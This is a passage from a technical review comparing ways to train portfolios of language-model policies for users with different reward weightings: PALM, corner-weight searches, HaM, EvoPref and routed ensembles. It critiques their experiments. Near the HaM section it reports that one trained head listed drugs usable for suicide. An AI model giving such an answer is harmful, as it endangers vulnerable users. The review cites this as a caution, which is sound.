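| RLVR-GSM | 1 | 7.8% | 9.6% | 26.9% |
| | 2 | 2.5% | 10.4% | 9.3% |
| | 3 | 2.3% | 4.5% | 6.4% |
| Safety Alignment | 1 | 44.5% | 60.6% | 81.3% |
| | 2 | 5.4% | 5.3% | 67.5% |
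| | 3 | 1.6% | 3.2% | 61.6% |
| | 4 | 0.04% | 1.0% | 53.2% |
| Helpful Assistants | 3 | 3.5% | 5.0% | 34.9% |
| | 4 | 3.4% | 4.5% | 30.2% |
| | 5 | 0.02% | 13.7% | 30.1% |
| | 6 | 0.00% | 1.0% | 26.3% |
| HelpSteer | 2 | 17.6% | 49.0% | 62.8% |
| | 3 | 14.2% | 38.4% | 50.5% |
| | 4 | 10.7% | 15.9% | 43.4% |
| | 5 | 6.8% | 14.6% | 41.3% |

PALM has the smallest gap at every portfolio size, except with two policies on Safety Alignment, where it practically ties with even spacing. On that task the two specialists alone leave a gap of only about 5 per cent, so the front must be close to a straight line, and choosing weights carefully can help little until the portfolio grows.

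The additive gap shows more exceptions, all in small portfolios. Besides the two-policy case on Safety Alignment, even spacing does better with one policy on the maths task (0.040 against 0.046), and random weights do better with three policies on HelpSteer (0.138 against 0.171). Kim and colleagues chose each portfolio by its multiplicative gap on a validation set, which may explain some of these exceptions.

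Results also varied between training runs. Over five repetitions of the maths task and three of HelpSteer, PALM had a smaller worst gap than even spacing in every repetition for all but one portfolio size. The exception was a portfolio of one policy on the maths task, where PALM's range of 7.0 to 8.3 per cent overlapped with even spacing's range of 7.9 to 11.2 per cent.

The gap of zero for six policies on Helpful Assistants means that, for all 200 test weights, some policy in the portfolio scored at least as well as the one MOD produced for exactly those weights. This could happen if the front had only a few corners, or if mixing specialists at a user's own weights doesn't give the best policy for that user, in which case the benchmark is too low.

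### Was the comparison fair?

A portfolio of K evenly spaced policies takes K training runs, but PALM trains more than K policies and discards some. It averaged 10.4 runs to produce three policies for the maths task. Comparing portfolios of equal final size is useful to a developer whose main expense is reviewing and serving models. A developer who spends mainly on training would want to know how PALM's three policies compare with ten evenly spaced ones, but Kim and colleagues don't report that comparison.

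The counts also leave out some of the runs used for tuning. In their first HelpSteer repetition, the researchers tried five combinations of grid and tolerance, which used 6, 7, 9, 9 and 11 runs, or 42 in total if the searches shared no policies. The table includes only the runs from the search that produced the final portfolio. The researchers also tuned the search and pruning tolerances separately, without enforcing all the conditions their theorem requires, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to the portfolios they tested.

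One ablation comes close to equalising the number of runs. It keeps the lazy search and the pruning but replaces PALM's grid with an evenly spaced grid of the same size. On HelpSteer, the worst gap rises from 10.7 to 13.0 per cent with four policies and from 6.8 to 9.8 per cent with five. On Safety Alignment, the worst additive gap rises from 0.053 to 0.52 with two policies but hardly changes with three or four. Much of PALM's advantage over plain even spacing therefore seems to come from training extra policies and keeping the useful ones, with the rest coming from the grid.

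Another ablation replaces set-cover pruning with clustering, which groups similar policies and keeps one representative of each group. With five policies on HelpSteer, this roughly doubles the worst gap, to 13.8 or 16.1 per cent depending on the clustering method. Clustering can merge or drop a policy that only a few users need, even if those users have no good substitute.

The even-spacing baseline is also weaker than its name suggests when there are three or more objectives. Kim and colleagues built the smallest even grid with at least K points and then drew K of them at random. With three objectives and five policies, the grid has six points: the three specialists and the three even compromises between pairs. The draw omits one of these, possibly a specialist, which a developer choosing by hand would probably keep. This omission probably explains why the gap on Helpful Assistants jumps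 to 13.7 per cent with five policies and falls to 1.0 per cent with all six.

Finally, the search and the final test relied on the same measured scores. On HelpSteer, every policy answered the same 100 prompts four times each, and the held-out test used new weights but the same prompts. If a policy happened to do well on those prompts, PALM would be more likely to select it, and the same luck would then improve the test result.

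### From four rewards to nineteen

HelpSteer's reward model has 19 dimensions, far too many to search directly. Kim and colleagues used correlations between the scores to pick, from 2,380 possible combinations, the four dimensions that overlap least. They chose coherence, safety, code readability and a general quality score called Prometheus. They then tested the same portfolios on weights spread over all 19 dimensions. PALM's worst gap rose from 17.6 to 20.6 per cent with two policies and from 14.2 to 16.7 per cent with three. PALM still did better than both baselines, except on the additive gap with three policies.

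The test covers users with broad tastes better than users who mainly want one quality. Half of its 100 weightings put all their weight on the original four dimensions, and 40 more came from an even distribution over all 19. Under that distribution the largest weight averages about 0.19, so a user who mainly wants one of the 15 omitted qualities would rarely appear. The researchers had also removed verbosity and complexity from the pool before choosing, so a user who cares about either may fare worse than these figures suggest.

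Kim and colleagues also claim that PALM's portfolios behave more diversely, and they illustrate this with the question about killing rabbits for fun. On Safety Alignment, PALM added the policy with about 0.70 of the weight on helpfulness to the two specialists, which avoided the near-duplicate answers that even spacing produced. However, the method doesn't guarantee such a difference, because it selects policies by their average scores without comparing their answers, and one prompt is little evidence that the difference is common.

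### Training at corner weights

Reinforcement-learning researchers had already developed adaptive searches that need no grid. The worst-served user either cares about only one objective or finds policies tied for best, so these searches consider only such weightings, called corner weights. The algorithm in *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* (2022) trains only at these weights and converges to a convex coverage set.

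On the quarter circle, the two specialists tie at equal weights, so the search trains the even compromise next. The compromise ties with one specialist at a helpfulness weight of 0.29 and with the other at 0.71, and training at those weights gives policies at 67.5° and 22.5°. The five policies are now at the five evenly spaced angles, which serve users better than five evenly spaced weights.

Corner weights also adjust to unequal reward scales. In the earlier example with helpfulness scored from 0 to 10, the specialists tie at a helpfulness weight of 1/11, the same weight that produces the even compromise.

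In the three-response example, the search first finds refusal and the full answer, then finds the cautious answer at equal weights. It must also train at the corner weights 0.4 and 0.6, because the convexity certificate allows for a loss of up to 11.8 per cent there. Neither run finds a better policy, which proves that the three policies are exactly optimal for everyone. As with PALM, confirming the coverage takes more training runs than there are policies in the portfolio.

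*Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization* (Alegre, Bazzan and colleagues, 2023) introduces GPI-LS, an algorithm that ranks the corners by how much improvement it can already guarantee. An optimistic search instead picks the corner with the largest possible improvement, but training there may yield none, as at 0.4 and 0.6. GPI-LS builds a composite policy that, in each situation, takes the action with the highest estimated long-run reward under any existing policy. With exact estimates, the composite is at least as good as the best existing policy. GPI-LS trains at the corner weight where the composite beats the best single policy by the most.

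Alegre and colleagues prove that GPI-LS finds a convex coverage set in finitely many steps if every run returns an optimal policy, and that if runs are imperfect, the resulting set still has bounded loss. They assume that a finite convex coverage set exists. On the quarter circle, each new policy creates new corners, so the search would never end without a tolerance like PALM's.

The composite policy needs an estimate of the long-run reward for each possible action. GRPO, which Kim and colleagues used to train their language models, compares several complete responses to each prompt instead of making such estimates. But the selection rule can work with other training methods. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026) keeps GPI-LS's corner weights but trains with PPO, a method also common for language models.

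PALM's grid limits the number of training runs in advance, whereas the number of corner weights can grow quickly with the number of objectives. Kim and colleagues cite GPI-LS but compare PALM only with even and random weights, so it is unclear which approach needs fewer runs to reach the same gap.

### Filling the largest holes

A developer can also try to fill the widest gaps between the policies' scores, instead of bounding the loss at untrained weights. *PA2D-MORL* (Hu and Luo, 2024) does this for simulated robots. Its algorithm maintains a population of policies and, in the main experiments, updates eight at a time. In the first third of training, it concentrates on pushing the whole front outward by training each selected policy in the direction that improves every objective at the same rate. To keep the population spread out, it divides the space of scores into angular sectors and picks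 one of the best policies in each at random.

For the rest of training, the algorithm uses half of its updates to fill holes in the front. It finds each policy's nearest neighbour, selects the pairs that are furthest apart, and trains the two policies in each pair in opposite directions to cover the space between them. It also trains the best policy for each objective further towards that objective, which extends the ends of the front. Each update continues from an existing policy, so filling a hole doesn't require a full training run from the starting model.

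Hu and Luo compared their method with three others on seven robot tasks, six with two objectives and one with three, and repeated each experiment six times. Their method had the highest average hypervolume on all seven tasks and the lowest sparsity on six. Its lead in hypervolume was sometimes negligible, as on the half-cheetah task, where it reached 5.787 million against 5.782 million for the runner-up.

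Removing the hole-filling step worsens both hypervolume and sparsity. On the walker, average hypervolume falls from 5.74 to 5.32 million and sparsity rises from 140 to 1,800. On the humanoid, hypervolume falls from 51.2 to 42.9 million and sparsity about doubles. Starting the step after four fifths of training instead of one third loses most of the benefit on both robots.

Searching by nearest neighbour can miss a hole between two clusters. If a front on the quarter circle has policies at 0°, 1°, 89° and 90°, each has a neighbour only 1° away, so the search misses the 88° hole. A wide hole does not always matter, however. On a straight front, the two end policies are enough for users with linear preferences, but policies in between would still help a committee that wants to choose a compromise directly. PALM would do no more runs on such a front once its upper bounds were low enough, leaving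 that committee without a compromise.

### Covering fairness rules instead of weights

The same approach works when users disagree about how to combine the rewards rather than how much each counts. In *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, Kim and colleagues search for a set of policies such that, for every fairness rule from *p* = −∞ to *p* = 1, some policy in the set achieves at least a fraction *a* of the best value.

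The search works because no policy's value falls as *p* increases, so the best achievable value doesn't fall either. If a policy's value at the lower end of an interval is at least *a* times the best value at the upper end, then the policy is therefore good enough for every rule in between. The algorithm trains a policy at one value of *p*, searches for the furthest *p* at which that policy is still good enough, and trains the next policy there. Each step of the search calls the policy oracle again to find the best value at another *p*.

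With N stakeholders, the algorithm can start at p = −ln N / ln(1/a) instead of −∞, because the fairness score there is at most 1/a times the reward of the worst-off stakeholder. For 12 stakeholders and a = 0.9, the starting value is about −23.6.

Kim and colleagues also propose a heuristic that needs less computation, making exactly one call per policy. It starts with the two ends of the range, then repeatedly trains at the midpoint of the interval that looks worst covered. To judge an interval, it takes the policy from the left end and compares its value at the right end with the best value there.

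They tested both methods on a simulated taxi that serves four routes, on allocating disaster aid to 12 groups of neighbourhoods, and on a mobile health programme that ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit, runs for mothers. In the health programme, policies determine which participants a health worker calls, and different fairness rules favour different ages and levels of education. For selected portfolio sizes, the table gives the lowest fraction of the best value that the portfolio achieves across a grid of fairness rules.

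| Setting | Policies | Full search (oracle calls) | Heuristic | Random p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster aid | 2 | 0.904 (9) | 0.921 | 0.890 |
| | 5 | 1.000 (62) | 0.921 | 0.889 |
| Health programme | 3 | 0.982 (15) | 0.938 | 0.929 |
| | 7 | 1.000 (69) | 0.990 | 0.953 |
| Taxi | 3 | 0.97 (44) | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| | 10 | 0.99 (144) | 0.92 | 0.65 |

No portfolio had more than ten policies, and the full search came within 1 per cent of the best value in every setting. For disaster aid, the heuristic did slightly better with two policies but did not improve with more. The full search missed its target once, achieving 0.87 instead of at least 0.90 with eight policies for the taxi. Kim and colleagues attribute this to randomness in training and the difficulty of finding exactly optimal policies.

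In these experiments an oracle call only had to pick the best of the policies the researchers had already trained, so 62 calls took little compute. If each call meant fine-tuning a language model, the full search would take far more compute than the heuristic's five runs. Kim and colleagues suggest starting each run from the policy for a nearby p, and prove that this policy is already close to optimal when the two values of p are close enough. The experiments don't measure how much training this would save, because the policies were already trained.

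## Training several policies together

In PALM and the corner-weight searches, each run trains one policy for one set of weights, and the policies differ only because the weights do. A developer can instead train all the policies at once, using a method that favors differences between them. Researchers have tried training for hypervolume, evolving a population of models, and routing each piece of training experience to the policy that already handles it best. None of them reports an approximation gap, so their results are better evidence of diversity and average quality than of how well the policies serve the worst-served user.

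### Training for hypervolume

Mukherjee and colleagues brought hypervolume training to language-model alignment in December 2024 with an algorithm called HaM. It trains K policies jointly to maximise the hypervolume of the whole set, so a policy adds to the total only by dominating points that the others don't.

HaM doesn't score the policies' own responses during training. It works from a fixed dataset of prompts and responses, and the score of a policy with parameters θ on objective j is a reward-weighted log-likelihood:

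L_j(θ) = average over the dataset of r_j(x, y) · log p(y|x; θ)

The reward r_j lies between 0 and 1, and p is the probability that the policy gives response y to prompt x. A policy scores well on objective j if it gives high probability to responses with high r_j. Log-likelihoods are negative, so HaM rescales each score L_j to L̄_j = max{(L_j + z)/z, 0}. The developer chooses z, which sets the hypervolume's reference point because any score of −z or below becomes zero.

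For K policies, HaM computes the hypervolume by inclusion–exclusion:

HV = Σ_S (−1)^(|S|−1) · Π_j min over k in S of L̄_j(θₖ)

The sum runs over every non-empty group S of policies. With two policies, it adds the areas of their two rectangles and subtracts the overlap. Five policies give 31 groups, eight give 255 and twenty give about a million, so the computation grows as 2^K, where K is the number of policies. For the small sets in the experiments, this computation is negligible compared with running the language model. Mukherjee and colleagues also describe an estimate based on random directions, whose computation grows only in proportion to K, but they didn't need to implement it.

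Storing K separate language models would take a lot of memory, so the policies share one model and differ only in the output head, the final matrix that turns the model's internal state into a probability for each possible next token. For a model with 6.7 billion parameters, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and internal states of length 4,096, each extra head adds about 200 million parameters, or 3 per cent. HaM trains the heads together with a LoRA adapter on the shared part. Training five heads this way takes about as much compute as training one ordinary policy.

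The formula also shows how training moves the policies apart. If two policies have scores (h₁, s₁) and (h₂, s₂), and policy 1 is the more helpful, raising h₁ increases the hypervolume at a rate of s₁, and raising s₁ increases it at a rate of h₁ − h₂. Policy 1 therefore trains as if its preference weights were in the ratio s₁ to h₁ − h₂. If the two policies are at 44° and 46° on the quarter circle, policy 1 trains with 97 per cent of the weight on helpfulness, which moves it away from policy 2. At 31.7° and 58.3°, each policy's weights are proportional to its scores, and the policies stop moving. This pair has the largest hypervolume measured from the origin, so training for hypervolume has the same bias towards the middle of the front as the measure itself.

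### What weighted likelihood can reach

That calculation treats the scores as average rewards, but HaM's scores are likelihoods, which limits how far the policies can spread. In the three-response example, if the dataset contains the refusal, the cautious answer and the full answer equally often, the policy that maximises the helpfulness likelihood gives each response a probability proportional to its helpfulness reward. It answers fully 62.5 per cent of the time and cautiously 37.5 per cent of the time, for an average helpfulness reward of 0.85. A policy trained directly on the reward would always answer fully, for an average of 1.

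A policy that is Pareto optimal for these likelihoods gives each response a probability proportional to its frequency in the data times its weighted reward, so here the policy is cautious 37.5 per cent of the time whatever the weights. A user who cares only about helpfulness therefore loses at least 15 per cent, however many heads the developer trains. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty favours high-reward responses much more strongly. At β = 0.1, it makes a response with reward 1 about 55 times as likely as one with reward 0.6, compared with 1.7 times under weighted likelihood.

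How well HaM works therefore depends on which responses the dataset contains. In some experiments, Mukherjee and colleagues added newly generated responses that scored highly on at least one objective. This technique came from earlier work, which had found limited benefits when the responses in a dataset lacked diversity.

### Submodularity and gradient ascent

Mukherjee and colleagues argue that gradient ascent "should work well" on this objective because hypervolume is monotone and submodular. Monotone means that adding a policy never lowers the hypervolume. Submodular means that a new policy adds no more to a large set than to a smaller set contained in it. Both properties concern choosing sets, as when a developer wants the best five policies from a finite list of finished ones. Repeatedly taking the policy that adds the most guarantees at least 63 per cent of the largest hypervolume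 that any five could achieve. *Lazy Greedy Hypervolume Subset Selection from Large Candidate Solution Sets* (2020) uses submodularity to speed up this selection by skipping unnecessary calculations.

HaM makes small changes to the parameters of K existing policies instead of choosing policies from a list, so submodularity does not guarantee that it will reach a good set. Suppose one head scores (0.6, 0.6) and another scores (0.5, 0.5). The second head's rectangle lies entirely inside the first's, so no small change to the second head affects the hypervolume, and its gradient is zero. As the first head improves, the second falls further behind. *Hybrid Algorithm for Multi-Objective Optimization by Greedy Hypervolume Maximization* (2015) identifies this as a major practical problem with hypervolume gradients, because points that become dominated stay where they are.

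A dominated head in HaM may still recover, though this is not certain. The heads share a model, so updates that improve one head also change the internal states that feed the others. Random variation between small batches of data may also briefly return a dominated head to the front.

Other researchers have changed the objective to solve the problem. *Multi-Objective Learning to Predict Pareto Fronts Using Hypervolume Maximization* (2021) sorts the solutions into successive fronts, within which no solution dominates another, and maximises each front's hypervolume separately. The trailing fronts eventually merge with the leading one. *Multi-objective Optimization by Uncrowded Hypervolume Gradient Ascent* (2020) instead pulls each dominated solution towards the nearest point on the boundary of the region that the set dominates. Either change would give the head at (0.5, 0.5) a direction to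 move in.

Policies that are close together but not dominated have a milder problem. If five policies lie at 41°, 43°, 45°, 47° and 49° on the quarter circle, the gradient for the middle one is only about 5 per cent as strong as for those at the ends, because its neighbours already dominate most of the area it could add. HaM uses the Adam optimiser, which largely evens out differences in gradient size. The problem is worse for methods that use each candidate's hypervolume contribution as its reward. *IB-GRPO* (2026), which trains language models to recommend sequences of learning material, compares candidates in pairs instead of using hypervolume rewards, because its candidates are so alike that their contributions become negligible.

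Even keeping the best set found so far doesn't guarantee reaching the maximum hypervolume. Evolutionary algorithms often hold a fixed number of solutions and decide after each step which to keep. Bringmann and Friedrich, in *Convergence of Hypervolume-Based Archiving Algorithms*, recall a proof that algorithms which consider one new solution at a time may never reach the set with the largest hypervolume. In *Bounding the Effectiveness of Hypervolume-Based (μ + λ)-Archiving Algorithms*, which Mukherjee and colleagues cite for submodularity, Ulrich and Thiele (2012) study how close such algorithms come to the optimum.

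### HaM's experiments

Mukherjee and colleagues tested HaM with five heads on two open language models, OPT-350M and OPT-6.7B. They fine-tuned both on 5,000 prompts, then trained OPT-350M for two more rounds, each with 500 more prompts and newly generated responses. The dialogue tasks used Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations, and the summarisation task used posts from Reddit.

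They compared HaM with two baselines. The first trains a separate model for each set of weights, using a weighted sum of the same likelihoods. The second, Rewards-in-Context (RiC), trains a single model with reward scores written into its prompts, and a user's weights determine which scores to ask for. The table shows which baselines HaM dominated, meaning that some point on HaM's front dominates every point on the baseline's.

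| Task | OPT-350M | OPT-6.7B | OPT-350M, extra rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless and helpful | both | weighted sums | neither |
| Harmless and humorous | both | both | both |
| Faithful and free of hallucination | RiC | RiC | weighted sums |
| Harmless, helpful and humorous | both | neither | both |

HaM dominated the baseline in 16 of the 24 comparisons, and Mukherjee and colleagues report no case of a baseline dominating HaM. However, HaM dominated in seven of eight comparisons on the small model and only four of eight on the large one. When they averaged the rewards along each front on the three-objective task, HaM was generally better than RiC but only slightly better than weighted sums or about equal to them. HaM still needed much less training than weighted sums, which required a separate training run for every weighting.

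As noted earlier, a weakness of these fronts is that they mix differences between policies with differences between prompts. Mukherjee and colleagues compare the fronts by dominance and don't report hypervolume scores, although HaM maximises hypervolume. Dominance is also all-or-nothing, since a single point outside HaM's front turns a clear lead into a draw.

Mukherjee and colleagues compared HaM with only one outside method, RiC. They left out reinforcement learning on weighted rewards, a multi-objective form of direct preference optimization, and rewarded soups, which average the parameters of specialist models, on the grounds that RiC had already outperformed all three. That result came from other experiments, and a ranking can change with the model, the data and the tuning. The omission matters because the weighted-sum baseline shares HaM's likelihood objective, which limits how far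 both sets of policies extend towards the ends of the front. Policies trained by reinforcement learning could extend further, and the experiments don't test whether HaM's would match them.

On OPT-350M, eight heads gave a front that clearly dominated the front from four. But more heads also produce more plotted points, and the best of many noisy scores tends to be higher than the best of a few, so some improvement would appear even if the extra heads were no different from the first four. The sample answers are better evidence that heads behave differently. When a user asked which drugs could be used for suicide, one head listed several, while another responded that it couldn't give medical advice and expressed concern. These answers also show that a portfolio trained for diversity can include policies that no developer should deploy.

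### Evolving a population of adapters

Evolutionary methods avoid the zero-gradient problem by not using gradients. *EvoPref* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) maintains a population of 32 LoRA adapters for a frozen, instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B. Each adapter turns the model into a different policy.

In each of 50 generations, every adapter answers the same 256 prompts. A reward model scores the answers for helpfulness, and a safety classifier (Llama Guard 3) checks them for harmlessness. Honesty is measured as the share of correct answers to 100 questions from the TruthfulQA benchmark. NSGA-II, a standard evolutionary method, then selects parents through contests between two adapters. The adapter on the better front wins. The first front contains the non-dominated adapters, the second contains those dominated only by first-front adapters, and so on. If both adapters are on the same front,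 the one with more distant neighbours wins.

EvoPref creates new adapters by adding random noise to a parent's parameters. Every ten generations, it increases the noise if more than a fifth of the offspring improve on their parents and reduces it if fewer do. In 30 per cent of cases, it also blends two parents. A LoRA adapter changes a weight matrix by the product of two thin matrices, B and A, and the average of two such products may not fit in one adapter of the same size. EvoPref therefore averages the Bs and the As separately. The result fits in one adapter, but it is not the average of the parents' changes. When the parents are blended equally, each parent's own change has a weight of one quarter, and the remaining half comes from multiplying one parent's B by the other's A.

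An archive keeps adapters that the population might lose. It divides the space of scores into 1,000 cells, with ten levels for each objective, and stores at most one adapter per cell. A new adapter enters if its cell is empty or if it dominates the adapter already there. One of the two parents in every blend comes from the archive. After 50 generations, archives held 187 adapters on average, of which Guo and colleagues class 34 per cent as mainly helpful, 28 per cent as mainly safe and 38 per cent as balanced.

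The archive tends to keep adapters that scored well by chance. An adapter that gives harmless responses 89 per cent of the time will score at least 90 per cent on about three in ten random batches of 256 prompts, and will then enter the archive in a higher cell than its true rate warrants. The algorithm doesn't rescore archived adapters, so a developer would need to retest them before relying on their recorded positions.

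### Does EvoPref cover more preferences?

Guo and colleagues ran every method 30 times with 48 GPU-hours per run. The table gives median results for EvoPref, two other multi-objective evolutionary methods (SMS-EMOA and MOEA/D) and two gradient methods that learn from preference comparisons (ORPO and DPO).

| Method | Coverage | Near-identical responses | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoPref | 82.5% | 11.0% | 0.84 |
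| SMS-EMOA | 78.2% | 14.1% | 0.82 |
| MOEA/D | 76.9% | 15.5% | 0.80 |
| ORPO | 70.0% | 20.6% | – |
| DPO | 67.1% | 23.3% | – |

Coverage here is the share of 50 prompt clusters on which a method reaches more than 60 per cent accuracy. It is measured over kinds of prompts, not preference weights, so coverage of 82.5 per cent does not mean that 82.5 per cent of users get a nearly optimal policy. The second column gives the share of prompts whose responses closely follow a common template.

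The comparison with gradient methods is uneven, because ORPO and DPO each produce one model while EvoPref produces an archive of more than a hundred. Two models that each succeed on 70 per cent of clusters can together cover more than 70 per cent if they fail on different ones. Guo and colleagues don't explain how they calculate one coverage figure from an archive's many accuracies. Even the random variant in their ablation study reached 68.8 per cent, more than DPO. A fairer comparison would use several gradient-trained policies with different preference weights. Lee and colleagues needed nine hours a run for a model of similar size, so 48 hours would be enough to train about five.

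EvoPref has a smaller lead over the other evolutionary methods, which also produce sets of adapters. It beats SMS-EMOA by 4.3 points. Guo and colleagues attribute EvoPref's advantage to the rules that preserve diversity. Coverage falls to 71.2 per cent without the archive and to 70.0 per cent without the preference for uncrowded adapters. Coverage is 75.1 per cent with a population of eight and 84.2 per cent with a population of 64.

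Guo and colleagues' theoretical argument for the archive doesn't support the result. It gives a lower bound of 1 − exp(−μT/(gᵐc)) on the expected share of distinct preference modes found, where μ is the population size, T the number of generations, gᵐ the number of cells and c the average number of cells per mode. With 32 adapters, 50 generations, 1,000 cells and c = 4, the bound is 33 per cent, but they state that the formula predicts about 80 per cent. Raising the bound to 80 per cent would take about 200 generations.

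EvoPref scored 75.5 per cent on the RewardBench benchmark, against ORPO's 75.0, and responded safely to 91.2 per cent of adversarial prompts, against ORPO's 89.7. The safety test used a classifier from the same family as the one that guided the evolution, and the final honesty test included the 100 questions used for selection. The results also omit scores for the starting model, which had already been instruction-tuned, so it is hard to tell how much the model improved over 1,600 evaluations of random changes to several million parameters.

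The evolved front also covers a fairly narrow range. It runs from adapters with helpfulness above 0.85 and harmlessness around 0.76 to adapters with harmlessness above 0.95 and helpfulness around 0.72. In the experiment by Li and colleagues described at the start, specialists built on another version of Mistral-7B gave between 39 and 99 per cent harmless responses. The tests used different prompts and judges, but the contrast suggests that small mutations produce only models close to the starting one and don't reach the far ends of the front.

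Evolution needs no gradients, so it used 24 gigabytes of memory, compared with 40 for the gradient methods. But an archive of 187 adapters is far too large for a safety team to review. Submodularity does help here, because a developer can greedily pick a few candidates from the archive, either by hypervolume or by the set-cover method that PALM uses.

*Evolutionary Soups* (2026) uses an evolutionary algorithm to train a gating network, which sets how much each of several expert modules contributes for each token. Every layer uses the same gating network, so the algorithm searches over one network instead of a full set of adapters.

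### Routing experience to the best policy

Zhang and colleagues make policies differ by dividing the training experience between them. Their algorithm starts with N randomly initialised policies and repeats four steps:

1. Draw a set of preference weights, and have randomly chosen members of the ensemble produce a batch of trajectories. A trajectory is one complete attempt at a task, such as a response to a prompt.
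2. Score every member on every trajectory, using the weighted reward that its own choice of actions would earn in the situations visited.
3. Route each trajectory to the member with the highest score.
4. Update each member with a standard reinforcement-learning method, using only the trajectories routed to it.

The aim is to maximise expected utility. On the quarter circle, with evenly spread users and perfect scoring and training, we can calculate each step exactly. Suppose two members start at 40° and 80°. They tie for a user with a helpfulness weight of 0.37, so the first member serves users above that weight and the second serves those below. Because weighted rewards are linear in the weights, the best single policy for a group is the one for its average weights. The average helpfulness weights are 0.68 and 0.18, so the members move to 24.9° and 77.4°. The dividing line then shifts to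 0.45, and the next update moves them to 20.9° and 74.0°. They converge to 18.4° and 71.6°. This pair has the highest expected utility but not the smallest worst loss, because the algorithm gives no extra importance to the worst-served user.

Routing can also leave a member idle. If one member always gives the cautious answer, scoring (0.6, 0.6), and another scores (0.5, 0.5), the cautious one gets every trajectory and the other never trains. This resembles the dominated head in HaM. Starting the members from different random policies makes this problem less likely but doesn't rule it out.

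In tasks with several steps, the scores are approximate because they treat the visited situations as fixed, whereas a member acting alone might have reached better ones. This problem doesn't arise for a language model that gives one response to one prompt, provided we treat the whole response as a single action, because the prompt doesn't depend on the policy.

### Why one member is enough

Zhang and colleagues justify the routing step with a lemma about a fixed set of policies. Suppose a user with weights w gets policy i with probability αᵢ. The user's expected weighted reward is then

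α₁J(π₁; w) + α₂J(π₂; w) + … + α_N J(π_N; w)

where J is here the weighted reward without a KL penalty. An average can't exceed its largest term, so always using the policy with the highest J is at least as good as any random mixture. For example, a user with weights (0.75, 0.25) gets 0.789 from the policy at 22.5° and 0.518 from the one at 67.5°. Tossing a coin between them gives 0.653.

The lemma assumes that utility is linear. A user who requires at least 0.5 on both objectives can't use either policy alone, since each scores 0.383 on one of them, but choosing between them by coin toss averages 0.653 on both. The lemma also leaves out the KL penalty, which favours mixtures because they stay closer to the reference model. In the three-response example with equal weights and β = 0.1, always refusing and always answering fully are each worth 0.390 after the penalty, while an even mixture is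 worth 0.459.

The lemma also compares only policies that a user picks once and uses for every prompt. If one member is better on medical questions and another on coding questions, choosing between them for each prompt can beat using either one throughout. A gating network like the one in *Evolutionary Soups* divides the work among members more finely than by prompt.

### Routed ensembles in practice

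For language models, Zhang and colleagues gave each member its own LoRA adapter and trained it with PPO. They used two small open models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B, and three datasets: HelpSteer2, UltraFeedback, and a synthetic one in which helpfulness trades off against safety. The table compares the hypervolume of a single policy, an ensemble that assigns trajectories to members at random, and the routed ensemble.

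| Model and dataset | Single policy | Random assignment | Routed ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Qwen, HelpSteer2 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Qwen, UltraFeedback | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Llama, HelpSteer2 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Llama, UltraFeedback | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

Comparing routing with random assignment shows what routing adds beyond having several policies. On the real datasets, it adds 0.07 in one case and at most 0.01 in the other three, all reported without error ranges. The 17 per cent improvement that Zhang and colleagues highlight for language models comes from synthetic data. These experiments took about an hour of computing, so larger runs might give a clearer answer.

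The gains are larger on simulated robots, where the researchers added routing to an existing method, Q-Pensieve, and used three members. Hypervolumes are in millions.

| Robot | Q-Pensieve alone | Random assignment | GPI-LS | Routed ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 4.85 | 3.17 | 5.00 | 5.17 |
| Hopper | 16.1 | 15.6 | 15.0 | 18.3 |
| Ant | 18.3 | 18.1 | 18.5 | 20.3 |

Random assignment does worse than Q-Pensieve alone on all three robots, which suggests that splitting the experience hurts performance unless the split is good. Some of the routed ensemble's leads are within the reported variation. On the ant, for instance, it scored 20.3 ± 1.6 against 18.5 ± 2.4 for GPI-LS, the corner-weight method from the previous section.

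However, an ensemble of three policies can offer more than three fixed behaviours. Q-Pensieve trains a policy that takes the preference weights as input, so each member can cover a range of trade-offs. On two simpler grid tasks, the routed ensembles found fronts of 10 points (Deep-Sea-Treasure) and 64 points (Fruit-Tree), because the underlying method learns sets of policies. The results therefore don't show how much of a front three separately reviewed models would cover.

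Routing helps most when different preferences call for very different behaviour. Zhang and colleagues measure this difference with a conflict coefficient, which is zero if the basis policies visit the same situations and take the same actions equally often. It reaches its maximum of K − 1 when K policies have nothing in common. In a test with two goals, moving the goals apart raised the coefficient from 0 to 0.74 and then to 1.00. The reward that routing saved during training rose from 0 to 5.8 and then to 36.0.

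### How many members to train

Zhang and colleagues tried ensembles of two to five members on the three robots. Three members gave the largest hypervolume for the half-cheetah (5.21 million) and the hopper (18.7 million), and five gave the largest for the ant (21.2 million). Adding a finished policy to a set can never reduce its hypervolume, so any decline beyond three members must come from training. A likely cause is that each member gets fewer trajectories when more members share the same experience. The ant might benefit from more than five members, the largest number tested.

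They also tested their theory's assumption that mixtures of a few basis policies can reproduce the optimal ones. For each set of weights, they measured the residual, which is the distance between the optimal behaviour and the closest mixture. Exact calculations on small problems confirmed that one policy is enough for aligned objectives and two for a straight front. For a curved front, the mean residual fell from 0.186 with three policies to 0.088 with five, 0.024 with nine and almost zero with 21.

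The hopper's optimal behaviour was much harder to reproduce. The mean residuals given earlier, 0.443 with three policies and 0.231 with 15, came from basis policies that the researchers selected from a pool of candidates. The three policies that the routing algorithm learned had a mean residual of 1.33, three times as large as the selected three, even though routing gave the largest hypervolume on this robot. Policies can evidently earn good rewards without matching the optimal behaviour, so the theory's assumption doesn't explain why the ensemble did well on the hopper.

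In a final test, the researchers allowed only two policies in a grid world where 21 policies were each optimal for some preference. The mean residual was 0.475, close to that of the three selected hopper policies, but the largest residual was 3.474, so the two policies matched the optimal behaviour far worse for some preferences than for others. The loss in value totalled 2,780 over 3,000 episodes, or about 0.93 per episode. This can't be converted into a percentage gap without the optimal policies' values.

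## Covering the space between trained policies

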